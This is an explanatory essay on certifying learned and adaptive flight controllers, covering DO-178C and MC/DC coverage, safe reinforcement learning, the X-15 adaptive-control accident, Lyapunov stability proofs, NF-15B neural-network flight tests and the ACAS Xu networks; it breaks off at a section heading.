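# What control theory, formal methods and aviation certification offer for certifying learned controllers

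## What certifying a learned controller requires

A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from rules written by an engineer. It controls a physical system, such as an aircraft, a spacecraft or a car, which control engineers call the plant. Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product complies with the authority's safety rules. Before making that finding, an aviation authority requires particular kinds of evidence from the applicant. Most of these were developed for physical parts and hand-written software, and several are no longer meaningful when the software is a trained network.

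An altitude hold for a small aeroplane shows the parts. Sensors measure height and vertical speed. Twenty times a second the controller turns the readings into a command for the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The aeroplane responds, and the sensors measure the response. An engineer might write the control rule by hand as

u = k₁(h* − h) − k₂v

where u is the elevator command, h* the selected height, h the measured height, v the vertical speed, and k₁ and k₂ two numbers that the engineer chooses. In the learned version a network takes the same readings and produces u from several thousand weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

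Safety is a property of the closed loop formed by the controller, the plant it controls and the sensors, but much software evidence concerns only the controller. Each command changes the next sensor reading, so a small error can die away or build into a growing oscillation. A network that matches a good pilot's commands to within one per cent on recorded flights may still fail to hold height, because its errors carry the aeroplane into states the recordings didn't cover.

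### Verification, validation and frozen networks

Suppose the requirement is to hold the selected height to within 50 feet in moderate turbulence. Verification means showing that the altitude hold does so. Validation means showing that the requirement is right, for example that 50 feet is close enough given other traffic, and that no requirement is missing, such as what should happen when the altimeter freezes. A system can pass verification and still be dangerous if a requirement is missing or wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects applicants to do both verification and validation. Its guidance is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners.

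Training makes it harder to separate a specification from the system it specifies. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* They explain that programmers used to write the rules deductively, whereas training generates them inductively, so the specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. For the altitude hold, a training simulator without frozen altimeters is a gap in the requirements, even though it looks like a tooling detail.

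Evidence must also apply to a specific version of the controller. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned systems, which the designer fixes before use, from learning systems, which keep adapting in operation. If the altitude hold keeps adjusting its weights in flight, it is no longer the network that engineers tested. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that such adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. Freezing the network removes that problem, but any later change then requires repeating the whole qualification process, as Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, a research consortium, had already brought together manufacturers, the FAA and NASA to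 discuss the question. Its *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) concluded that the first uses in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service.

### From severity to a probability and an assurance level

In civil aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on how severe a failure would be. The FAA circular sorts failure conditions into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each. Industry standards assign the same classes design assurance levels, from A to E, which specify how rigorous development must be.

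| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
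| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

The FAA recounts the origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore wanted all system-caused catastrophes together to stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that total for a whole aeroplane proved onerous, so the authority assumed no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record in service. It adds that the values are not accident-rate goals and that meeting them is not sufficient on its own.

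Besides meeting the numerical limit, a design must ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely. Designers meet both requirements with redundancy. If each of two independent channels fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a one-hour flight, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation assumes independence, and the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two copies of the same network, given the same readings, produce the same wrong command at the same time, so duplicating the computer protects against a broken chip but not against a badly trained policy.

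Design errors have no wear-out rate to include in a failure calculation, because a faulty line of code gives the same wrong answer whenever the triggering input arrives. For simple equipment, the FAA allows engineers to find such errors by exhaustive testing. For complex systems, it accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. A level A grade therefore reflects how carefully a team worked, not a measured failure rate below one in a billion hours. Engineers infer that such software will rarely fail from their own judgement and from decades of service with software built in this way. Learned controllers have no comparable service record.

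### How DO-178C builds confidence in hand-written code

The rigour in certifying airborne software comes from DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA. The FAA and its European counterpart accept it as a means of compliance, a recognised method of showing that a rule is met. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the reasoning for the previous edition, DO-178B, whose scheme DO-178C keeps. It starts from the observation that the statistical quality control that works for physical devices does not work for software, and that conclusions about software quality are risky unless every possible input has been tried.

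The standard relies instead on links between requirements, code and tests. Engineers write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for. They then derive tests from the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. A tester who derived tests from the code would tend to treat its output as correct and would miss any requirement that nobody had implemented.

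Requirements-based tests can show that the intended functions work, but they cannot rule out unintended ones, because code that no requirement mentions may never run during the tests. Engineers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. When some code has not run, they must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the code performs a function that nobody wanted. Level C requires every statement to have run. Level B also requires every decision to have come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

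A condition is a single true-or-false term, and a decision is the whole expression built from such terms. MC/DC requires tests in which each condition, by itself, changes the outcome of its decision. Let the altitude hold disengage if the pilot presses the disconnect button (A) or the altimeter reports a fault (B). Three tests are enough:

| Test | A: button pressed | B: altimeter fault | Disengage? (A or B) |
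|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | false |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the button, tests 2 and 3 differ only in the altimeter fault, and the outcome changes in both cases. Weaker criteria can miss real mistakes. Tests 1 and 3 alone satisfy decision coverage, yet a program that ignored the altimeter would pass them. Another pair of tests, with both conditions true and then both false, changes every condition and the outcome, but a program with "and" mistyped for "or" would still pass.

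MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests. A decision with n independent conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of five pieces of level A avionics in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. With 36 separate inputs, MC/DC might take 37 tests, while trying all combinations at a hundred per second would take about 22 years.

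### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

Requirements are the first part of certification to fail, though for a controller they fail only partly. Engineers can still check the top-level requirement for the altitude hold, a 50-foot band, however the weights were produced. They cannot refine it into low-level requirements, because nobody can write one for an individual weight. For functions that interpret images, even the top-level requirement cannot be fully written. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, gives the example of runway detection. No text or model can set out every way a runway may look across weather, light and sensor bias, so developers collect very large numbers of images and hope that the data complete the requirement.

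The next step that fails is tracing each part of the software to a requirement. Vidot and colleagues describe the trained network as one large arithmetic expression in weights and biases, none of which can be traced to a functional requirement. A reviewer of hand-written code can point to the line that handles an altimeter fault and object to a line that serves no requirement. In a network, every weight contributes a little to many outputs, so the reviewer can't point to the part that handles a given fault or identify a surplus weight.

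Engineers still run requirements-based tests on a learned controller. A failed test is as informative as it is for hand-written code, but a passed test is weaker evidence that the controller behaves well at untested inputs. An engineer who reads hand-written code can see, for example, that a single formula applies from 1,000 to 10,000 feet and choose a few heights to test it. A typical network divides its range of inputs into a great many small regions, each with its own formula. Training sets the boundaries between these regions, and the requirements don't mention them, so good behaviour at 4,000 and 4,100 feet is weak evidence of good behaviour at 4,050 feet.

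Structural coverage fails most completely, because a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. The program that runs a common type of network is a short loop that, for each unit in each layer, multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds them up, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. One pair of readings is enough to run every statement. Apart from the loops themselves, the only decision is whether the sum is negative, and it has a single condition. Among thousands of units some sums will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so that decision takes both outcomes within the same run. One test case thus satisfies statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC together. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, makes the same point.

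Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would leave the coverage at 100 per cent. The measure still applies to the loop, which an engineer wrote and can certify in the ordinary way, but the weights determine the behaviour, and a coverage tool treats them as data. One could redefine the measure to require every unit to produce both a zero and a positive output at some point in the tests. That would take more than one test, but it would still not connect any unit to a requirement, and that connection let coverage expose unintended functions.

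Bezzecchi and colleagues raise the further difficulty that converting a trained network to run on an aircraft can slightly change its behaviour. Developers train the network on powerful computers and then convert it for small certified processors, often storing each weight with fewer bits. Results from the training machine therefore may not hold on the aircraft.

Vidot and colleagues expect the regulation to stay the same for networks that finish learning before use, so the system must still perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions. But they find no recognised way to show that it does. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, AVSI's report and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) both found that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. European regulators have proposed to supplement it with learning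 assurance, planned activities that give confidence in the data, the training process and the resulting model. Their guidance papers began with supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and as of 2024 left reinforcement learning for later, according to Bello and colleagues. That order is awkward for control, where reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to obtain a policy.

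### What safe reinforcement learning offers

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For the altitude hold the reward might be high when the aeroplane stays near its selected height with gentle elevator movements. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. Its standard form introduces a cost c next to the reward r and solves

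maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ the action that the policy takes there, the sums run over a flight, and E is the average over flights. The designer picks d. If c charges one unit the first time the aeroplane leaves its 50-foot band and nothing afterwards, then d = 0.01 means that at most one flight in a hundred may leave the band, on average.

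A common method of solving this is to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty weight adjusted during training. The training program raises λ while the average cost exceeds d and lowers it, never below zero, when the cost falls under d. The practical advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is that the designer sets an explicit limit instead of guessing how many points of reward a stall should forfeit. Training then looks for the best performance within that limit. Some versions also try to respect the limit during training, which matters if the trials use real hardware.

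As evidence for certification, though, the constraint has several weaknesses, some of which a better algorithm could repair more fully than others. One is that it limits only the average cost, even when cost grows with the severity of the deviation. A policy with a deviation of cost 1 in one flight per hundred has an expected cost of 0.01, as does a policy with a deviation of cost 100 in one flight per ten thousand. Both satisfy the constraint equally well, but the aviation scheme would put the two deviations in different severity classes with different ceilings. Tighter objectives exist, such as a limit on the average cost over the worst one per cent of flights, or on the worst case within a given set of disturbances.

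Counting only catastrophes would also remove the averaging problem, because the expected cost would then equal the probability of a catastrophe per flight, and the designer could set d to 10⁻⁹. But training would include almost no catastrophes to learn from. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷ per flight, a hundred times too high, a million simulated flights would still have about a 90% chance of producing none. The measured cost would then be zero, the multiplier λ would stay at zero or fall to it, and nothing in training would show that the policy was unacceptable.

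The simulator is the harder problem, because the constraint averages over the starting states, gusts and sensor errors that the simulator generates, and service conditions follow a different distribution. Suppose that ice blocks the altimeter's pressure port once in 100,000 flight hours, that the simulator contains no such event, and that the policy always loses the aeroplane when it happens. The simulated cost can be exactly zero while the failure rate in service is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten thousand times the ceiling for a catastrophic condition. Running more simulations would not reveal the problem. Training can make it worse by favouring behaviour that scores well only because the simulator gets some piece of physics wrong. The FAA holds that any safety analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions and data, which the applicant has to identify and justify.

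Constraining expected cost during training is a good way to look for a safer policy, but the trained policy still needs checking like any other. The expected cost describes behavior only in the simulator until someone shows that the simulator resembles real flight conditions.

### Five questions

A mathematical proof, a flight test or a backup system can also support a true statement that covers less than it seems to. The five questions below help to establish what any such evidence covers. The answers are for an imaginary altitude hold that engineers trained with d = 0.01, froze, and then ran through 10,000 simulated one-hour flights. It left the band in 60 of them.

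1. What was learned? A fixed network that turns height error and vertical speed into an elevator command. The disengage logic is hand-written, so ordinary DO-178C methods apply to it.
2. What property was claimed? That fewer than one flight in a hundred leaves the 50-foot band. This concerns the closed loop, and it is a claim about frequency. It puts no limit on how far the aeroplane strays once outside.
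3. What was assumed? That the simulator's aerodynamics and gusts match the real ones, that the altimeter works, and that the network on the aircraft computer behaves like the one on the training machine.
4. What evidence was produced? The 10,000 flights, with a measured rate of 0.6 per cent. They are a sample from the simulator and prove nothing about individual states that the sample missed.
5. What gap remains? Blocked altimeters, for a start, and whether 50 feet was the right requirement. If leaving the band counted even as a major failure, the ceiling would be about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times lower than the rate in the claim.

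## Flight controllers that adapt in the air, and the stability proofs behind them

A frozen controller cannot adjust when ice, damage or a fault changes the aircraft. Control engineers call a controller adaptive if it measures how the plant responds during operation and uses the measurements to change its own parameters. In the altitude hold, those parameters would be k₁ and k₂, called gains. The gain k₁ sets how much elevator the controller applies per foot of height error. Test pilots were flying with adaptive controllers by the late 1950s, so engineers have a long record of what can go wrong when a controller changes in flight.

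### The X-15 and its gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket aeroplane that climbed almost out of the atmosphere and glided back in about 12 minutes. A tail surface that turns the aircraft sharply in thick air has almost no effect near the top of the climb, so no single gain suits the whole flight. The US Air Force and NASA therefore fitted the third X-15 with an adaptive system, the MH-96, described in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). The pilot's stick set a desired rate of pitch or roll, and the system multiplied the difference between desired and measured rate by a gain to move the tail surfaces. A gain changer raised the gain until the loop began a small, rapid oscillation, a sign that it had reached the edge of instability. It then kept the oscillation below a preset size by adjusting the gain, which rose as thinner air damped the oscillation and fell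 again when the aircraft returned to thicker air.

The system learned only a gain for each axis. Its designers wanted the aircraft to respond in nearly the same way in all flight conditions, without measuring airspeed or knowing the aerodynamics accurately in advance. It largely achieved this over 65 flights, which began in December 1961 and reached 354,200 feet. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier during re-entry.

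The design depended on the measured oscillation being a reliable sign of how close the loop was to instability. NASA found several conditions in which it was not. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's commands could look like oscillation and push the gain too low. Slack in the mechanical linkage could hide the oscillation during re-entry, so the gain stayed at its maximum while the air thickened. The most serious problem came from large commands, which saturated the electronics and masked the rapid signal the gain changer used, so the gain rose past the critical value. The oscillation then grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their maximum rate, about 26 degrees per second, and then sustained itself. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all the control available for roll. This made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on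 two flights.

### The loss of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the third X-15 when a motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of the climb, and at 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. It came out of the spin at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft broke up at 10:34:54, and Adams died.

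The investigators disagreed mostly about the events before the spin. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance degrading control and adding to the pilot's workload. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the equipment. They conclude that Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance, and find no evidence that disorientation affected him during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. They blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting him to signs of malfunction.

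Both accounts attribute the breakup to the adaptive system. NASA's biography says that Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and pulling out of the dive before the oscillation began. Barshi and colleagues add that he could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, which he apparently forgot to do under an extremely high workload. In his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the computer scientist John Rushby attributes the crash simply to adaptive control, which leaves out the electrical fault that started the sequence. The adaptive controller then turned a dive that the pilot might have survived into a breakup. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

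### A proof that an adaptive loop is stable

The MH-96 came with no guarantee that the loop would stay stable while its gain changed. Later theory provided such guarantees for other adaptive controllers. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced in simulation how the controller behaved on the last flight, then used the newer theory to design a replacement.

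Most of the theory uses Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state of a system. It is zero at the state where the system should settle, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl behaves roughly like this when there is friction. An engineer who finds such a function has proved, without simulating every possible trajectory, that the system can never move to a state with a higher V than it started with.

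A one-variable plant is enough to show the method. Let x be the deviation from a desired pitch rate, and suppose that

x' = θx + u

where x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control command and θ is an unknown constant. If θ is positive, the deviation grows when nobody corrects it. The controller keeps an estimate θ̂ of θ and applies

u = −θ̂x − kx,  with  θ̂' = γx²

where k and γ are positive numbers that the designer picks. The term −θ̂x is meant to cancel the unknown part, −kx brings the deviation down, and γ sets the speed of adaptation. Substituting u into the plant gives x' = (θ − θ̂)x − kx. Now take

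V = x²/2 + (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ)

which adds the squared deviation to the squared error of the estimate. Since θ is constant, its rate of change is

V' = x·x' − (θ − θ̂)θ̂'/γ
 = (θ − θ̂)x² − kx² − (θ − θ̂)x²
 = −kx²

The designer chose the update rule so that the two terms containing the unknown θ cancel. V therefore never increases, so x and the estimate stay bounded. V also cannot fall below zero, so the total of kx² over all time is finite. Because x changes at a limited speed, that total would be infinite if x kept returning to a large value, so x goes to zero.

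The estimate θ̂ need not reach θ, because adaptation stops once x is zero. With θ = 2, k = 1 and γ = 1, and with x starting at 1 and θ̂ at 0, the deviation first grows to about 1.41 and then shrinks to zero, while θ̂ settles at about 2.41. If x starts at 2 instead, θ̂ settles at about 3.24. Both values are large enough to stabilise the plant, but neither is the true one, so an engineer would be wrong to read the final estimate as a measurement of the aircraft. The proof also guarantees only that x stays below the starting value of √(2V), a loose bound that is 2.24 in the first case and can't be computed without a bound on the unknown θ. Meeting a requirement such as a 50-foot band takes a guarantee about the whole path.

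For a plant with many variables, finding V is much harder, and researchers have trained neural networks to serve as the function.

### Removing the proof's assumptions

The proof is correct for the equations above, so its value for a real aircraft depends on how well they describe it. Suppose a steady gust adds a constant d to the plant. Then V' = −kx² + xd, which is positive when x is small and has the same sign as d. The estimate can only grow, since γx² is never negative, and with a constant gust it grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of time. In the equations this does no harm, because a higher gain only pushes x closer to zero, but a real loop can tolerate only a certain amount of gain.

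That limit comes from unmodelled dynamics, the parts of the plant that the engineer left out of the model, such as the lag of an actuator. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that a small unmodelled lag can destabilise a standard adaptive controller. They took a plant modelled as y' = −y + 2u, where u is the input and y is the output, and added a well-damped lag that settles in about a third of a second. In transfer-function notation, the simple plant is 2/(s + 1) and the lag is 229/(s² + 30s + 229). With plain feedback u = −Ky, the simple model is stable for every positive K. With the lag included, the loop becomes unstable when K exceeds about 17, and it then oscillates at about 16 radians per second. In their simulations, a sinusoidal command near that frequency drove the adaptive gains up until the loop was unstable, and so did a steady command combined with a small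 sinusoidal disturbance. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists this among several published examples of unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances destabilising an adaptive controller.

Actuator limits break the proof in a different way, because V' = −kx² holds only if the plant receives the command the controller computed. In the example with θ = 2, if |u| cannot exceed 1, a deviation of 1 grows at a rate of at least 2 − 1 = 1, whatever the estimate. θ̂ keeps rising, even though a larger estimate can no longer change the control. The X-15's tail surfaces had a similar limit on how fast they could move. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) re-examines the accident with a Lyapunov-based design that accounts for saturation.

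The model's structure must also be right. If damage reversed the effect of the control, making the plant x' = θx − u, each increase in θ̂ would make the deviation grow faster. The textbook's ideal case for one family of adaptive controllers assumes that the engineer knows the sign of the control's effect, the delay between command and response, and an upper limit on the plant's complexity.

Engineers responded by changing the update rule. A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small, so minor gusts cannot keep pushing the estimate upward, but the proof then shows only that x ends up near zero. Projection keeps θ̂ within a range that the engineer believes contains θ, which stops the gain from drifting past a known limit. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps every signal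 bounded for a class of one-variable plants that includes the one in Rohrs's counterexample. Their result holds for any command. They describe most earlier fixes as qualitative or local, and often dependent on a command that varies enough to reveal the parameters. Boundedness is still a weak property for an aircraft, because a large oscillation is also bounded.

L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in the 2000s, sets γ very high so that the estimates follow changes quickly, then passes the command through a low-pass filter to remove rapid variations that might excite unmodelled dynamics. Its proponents claim that the filter allows fast adaptation without loss of robustness. Critics, including Petros Ioannou, object that the filter limits how quickly a correction can act, however fast the estimates are, and that a very high γ causes numerical problems on a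 real computer. They also argue that with fast enough adaptation the scheme behaves much like a fixed linear controller. If so, it would be easier to certify, mainly because it would adapt very little.

More recent proofs cover much more general plants and state explicitly how much model error they tolerate. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows an unmodelled term no larger than δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖), where ‖Y‖ and ‖U‖ measure the size of the outputs and inputs, for δ up to a threshold δ₀. The paper notes that when the model is a neural network, a larger network may fit the plant more closely and leave a smaller error, but may also respond more sharply to its inputs, which lowers δ₀. It leaves the calculation of this trade-off to future work. An applicant would need that calculation for their particular network and aircraft before relying on the theorem.

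### Neural networks on a modified F-15

NASA tested neural-network adaptation on a heavily modified F-15 research aircraft. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, engineers engaged the network in 2006 and let it learn in flight while they introduced failures through the flight control system. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports the results when the left stabilator, half of the moving horizontal tail, stopped responding.

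The basic controller compared the aircraft's motion with a reference model of good handling and used a simplified aerodynamic model to compute the surface commands. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections. Each was essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, and 80 times a second the update rule changed each weight according to the product of the control error and the corresponding input. In the scalar example x is both the error and the input, so its rule contains x². The designers also included the remedies from the theory, with a damping term to restrain the weights, fixed limits to cap them, and dead zones to stop learning from small errors. Engineers set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they observed while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The learning software ran on a separate research processor, while the flight-critical processor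 held the limits and safety monitors.

The simulated failure froze the left stabilator at its trim position, the setting for steady flight, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitching moment and a strong roll. Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Without a failure both gave a 2 for fine tracking. Their ratings with the failure were:

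| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement with the networks. Pitch response generally got better, and in one case unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30 per cent. But pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The pilots had also adapted. Pilot A's rating without the networks improved from 5 to 3 after some practice, and the pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally without noticing. This left the networks less to improve and changed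 the signals they learned from.

The engineers traced the roll oscillation to particular weights by recording the weights at the end of each task, holding them constant in a linear model, and varying them one at a time. One weight in the pitch network reduced the unwanted coupling but distorted the roll response. A larger value of a certain weight in the roll network would have restored normal roll, with no apparent drawback. But even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, a standard protection against harmful drift, so that weight hardly moved. Shrinking the dead zone would let the network respond, but might make it too sensitive.

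Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the earlier F-15 flights showed potential for improvement when simulated damage made the aircraft less stable, but little or none when a control surface failed. In a separate summary for NASA, Bosworth says that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model had predicted, so the simulated destabilisation was milder than planned. The flights are good evidence about two kinds of failure, flown by test pilots on one aircraft, but they don't show how the networks would behave under damage that was not simulated.

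### Why stability margins do not carry over

No aircraft matches its model exactly, and Rushby mentions dents, dirt, paint and weight distribution as reasons. Engineers allow for such differences with stability margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, expressed as an angle at the frequency where a signal going once round the loop returns at its original size. In Rohrs's plant with fixed feedback K = 4, the gain margin is 17/4, or about 4.3, and the phase margin is about 51 degrees, which corresponds to 0.13 seconds of extra delay. Designers of flight controls commonly ask for at least a factor of 2 and 45 degrees, so this loop would pass.

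Both numbers describe a linear loop with constant gains. If an adaptive controller passes through K = 4 in flight, the calculation is right for that moment, but a minute later adaptation may have raised K to 18. The response also depends on the size of the signal. Doubling x in the scalar example quadruples the speed of adaptation, so a test with small inputs may miss an instability that large ones trigger. The X-15's gain changer deliberately used up the gain margin by raising the gain until the loop was about to become unstable. After the F-15 flight, engineers froze the recorded weights to get a linear model that explained the oscillation. To use the same method for approval, they would need to cover every set of weights that adaptation could reach, and the changes from one set to another.

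### Obstacles to certification

Rushby lists the X-15 accident as the first difficulty and then gives three technical ones. The basic controller and the adaptation share the control task and can interfere with each other. Engineers cannot verify stability against a model in advance, because the controller learns its model during flight. And DO-178B expects software to be a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, which this software is not. He thinks advanced control theory could overcome the first two technical difficulties, but offers no such remedy for the third.

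The objection about determinism needs some qualification, because the F-15's update rule was itself fixed code that produced the same weights whenever it received the same sequence of sensor readings. Engineers could trace and test that code, but they could not trace the control law that resulted from an hour of flying, because it depended on what happened during that hour. For now, the approvals that regulators are preparing exclude learning in service.

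Requirements are also hard to specify, particularly for damaged aircraft, the most common argument for adaptation. Rushby points out that a certification case would have to state what damage it assumes, and he considers this almost impossible to do usefully because, for example, a surface may come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes had a related difficulty in their tests. There were established criteria for how closely pitch should follow a pitch command, but none for how much unwanted roll is acceptable, so they could tell that the coupling between pitch and roll had fallen but not whether it had fallen enough.

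Rushby sees a better case for adaptation in routine flight. Conventional aircraft often switch between preset gains for different speeds, altitudes and weights. There can be as many as 30 sets of gains, and each needs certification. An adaptive controller could replace many of them if it operated inside limits enforced by a simpler certified controller. He notes that handling damage might require removing those limits, and the difficulties would then return.

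NASA has taken a cautious approach on its Space Launch System, the rocket for its crewed Moon missions. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall describe an adaptive component that adjusts the response of a conventional controller with preset gains, to add performance and robustness. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* says the design borrows concepts from the X-15. The component behaved within expectations on the rocket's first flight, which had no crew. The rocket carried four astronauts for the first time on 1 April 2026, as Military Aerospace reported in *Artemis II launch marks new era in lunar exploration*. A normal ascent gives only weak evidence about such a component, because the conventional controller should need little adjustment.

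## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and proofs about trained networks

For some frozen networks, engineers can prove before flight that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. Researchers developed many of the methods for such proofs on a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn away from another aircraft. The networks imitate an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. They are a research benchmark and not part of the fielded system.

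### From a table to 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. ACAS X is a newer design for the same purpose, and ACAS Xu is its variant for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it picks one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict" (no turn).

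The designers computed the advisories in advance with dynamic programming. They gave a high cost to near-collisions and a low cost to alerts, and modelled how likely each next state of the encounter was. In simplified form, the score of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the minimum is over the next advisory a′. The costs at the end of an encounter are known, so a program can start there and work backwards through all earlier states. It stores the scores in a table. In flight, the aircraft looks up its current state and takes the advisory with the lowest score.

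According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware, so the designers trained networks to reproduce the scores. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There is a separate network for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of separation and five previous advisories, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and produces five scores. Each has about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

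Training was easier to supervise than in most control problems because the table already contained the right answers. A program can check a table entry by entry, but it can't check a network this way because a network responds to every possible combination of distance, angle and speed. Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks because faults could lie between the tested points.

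### What a verifier has to decide

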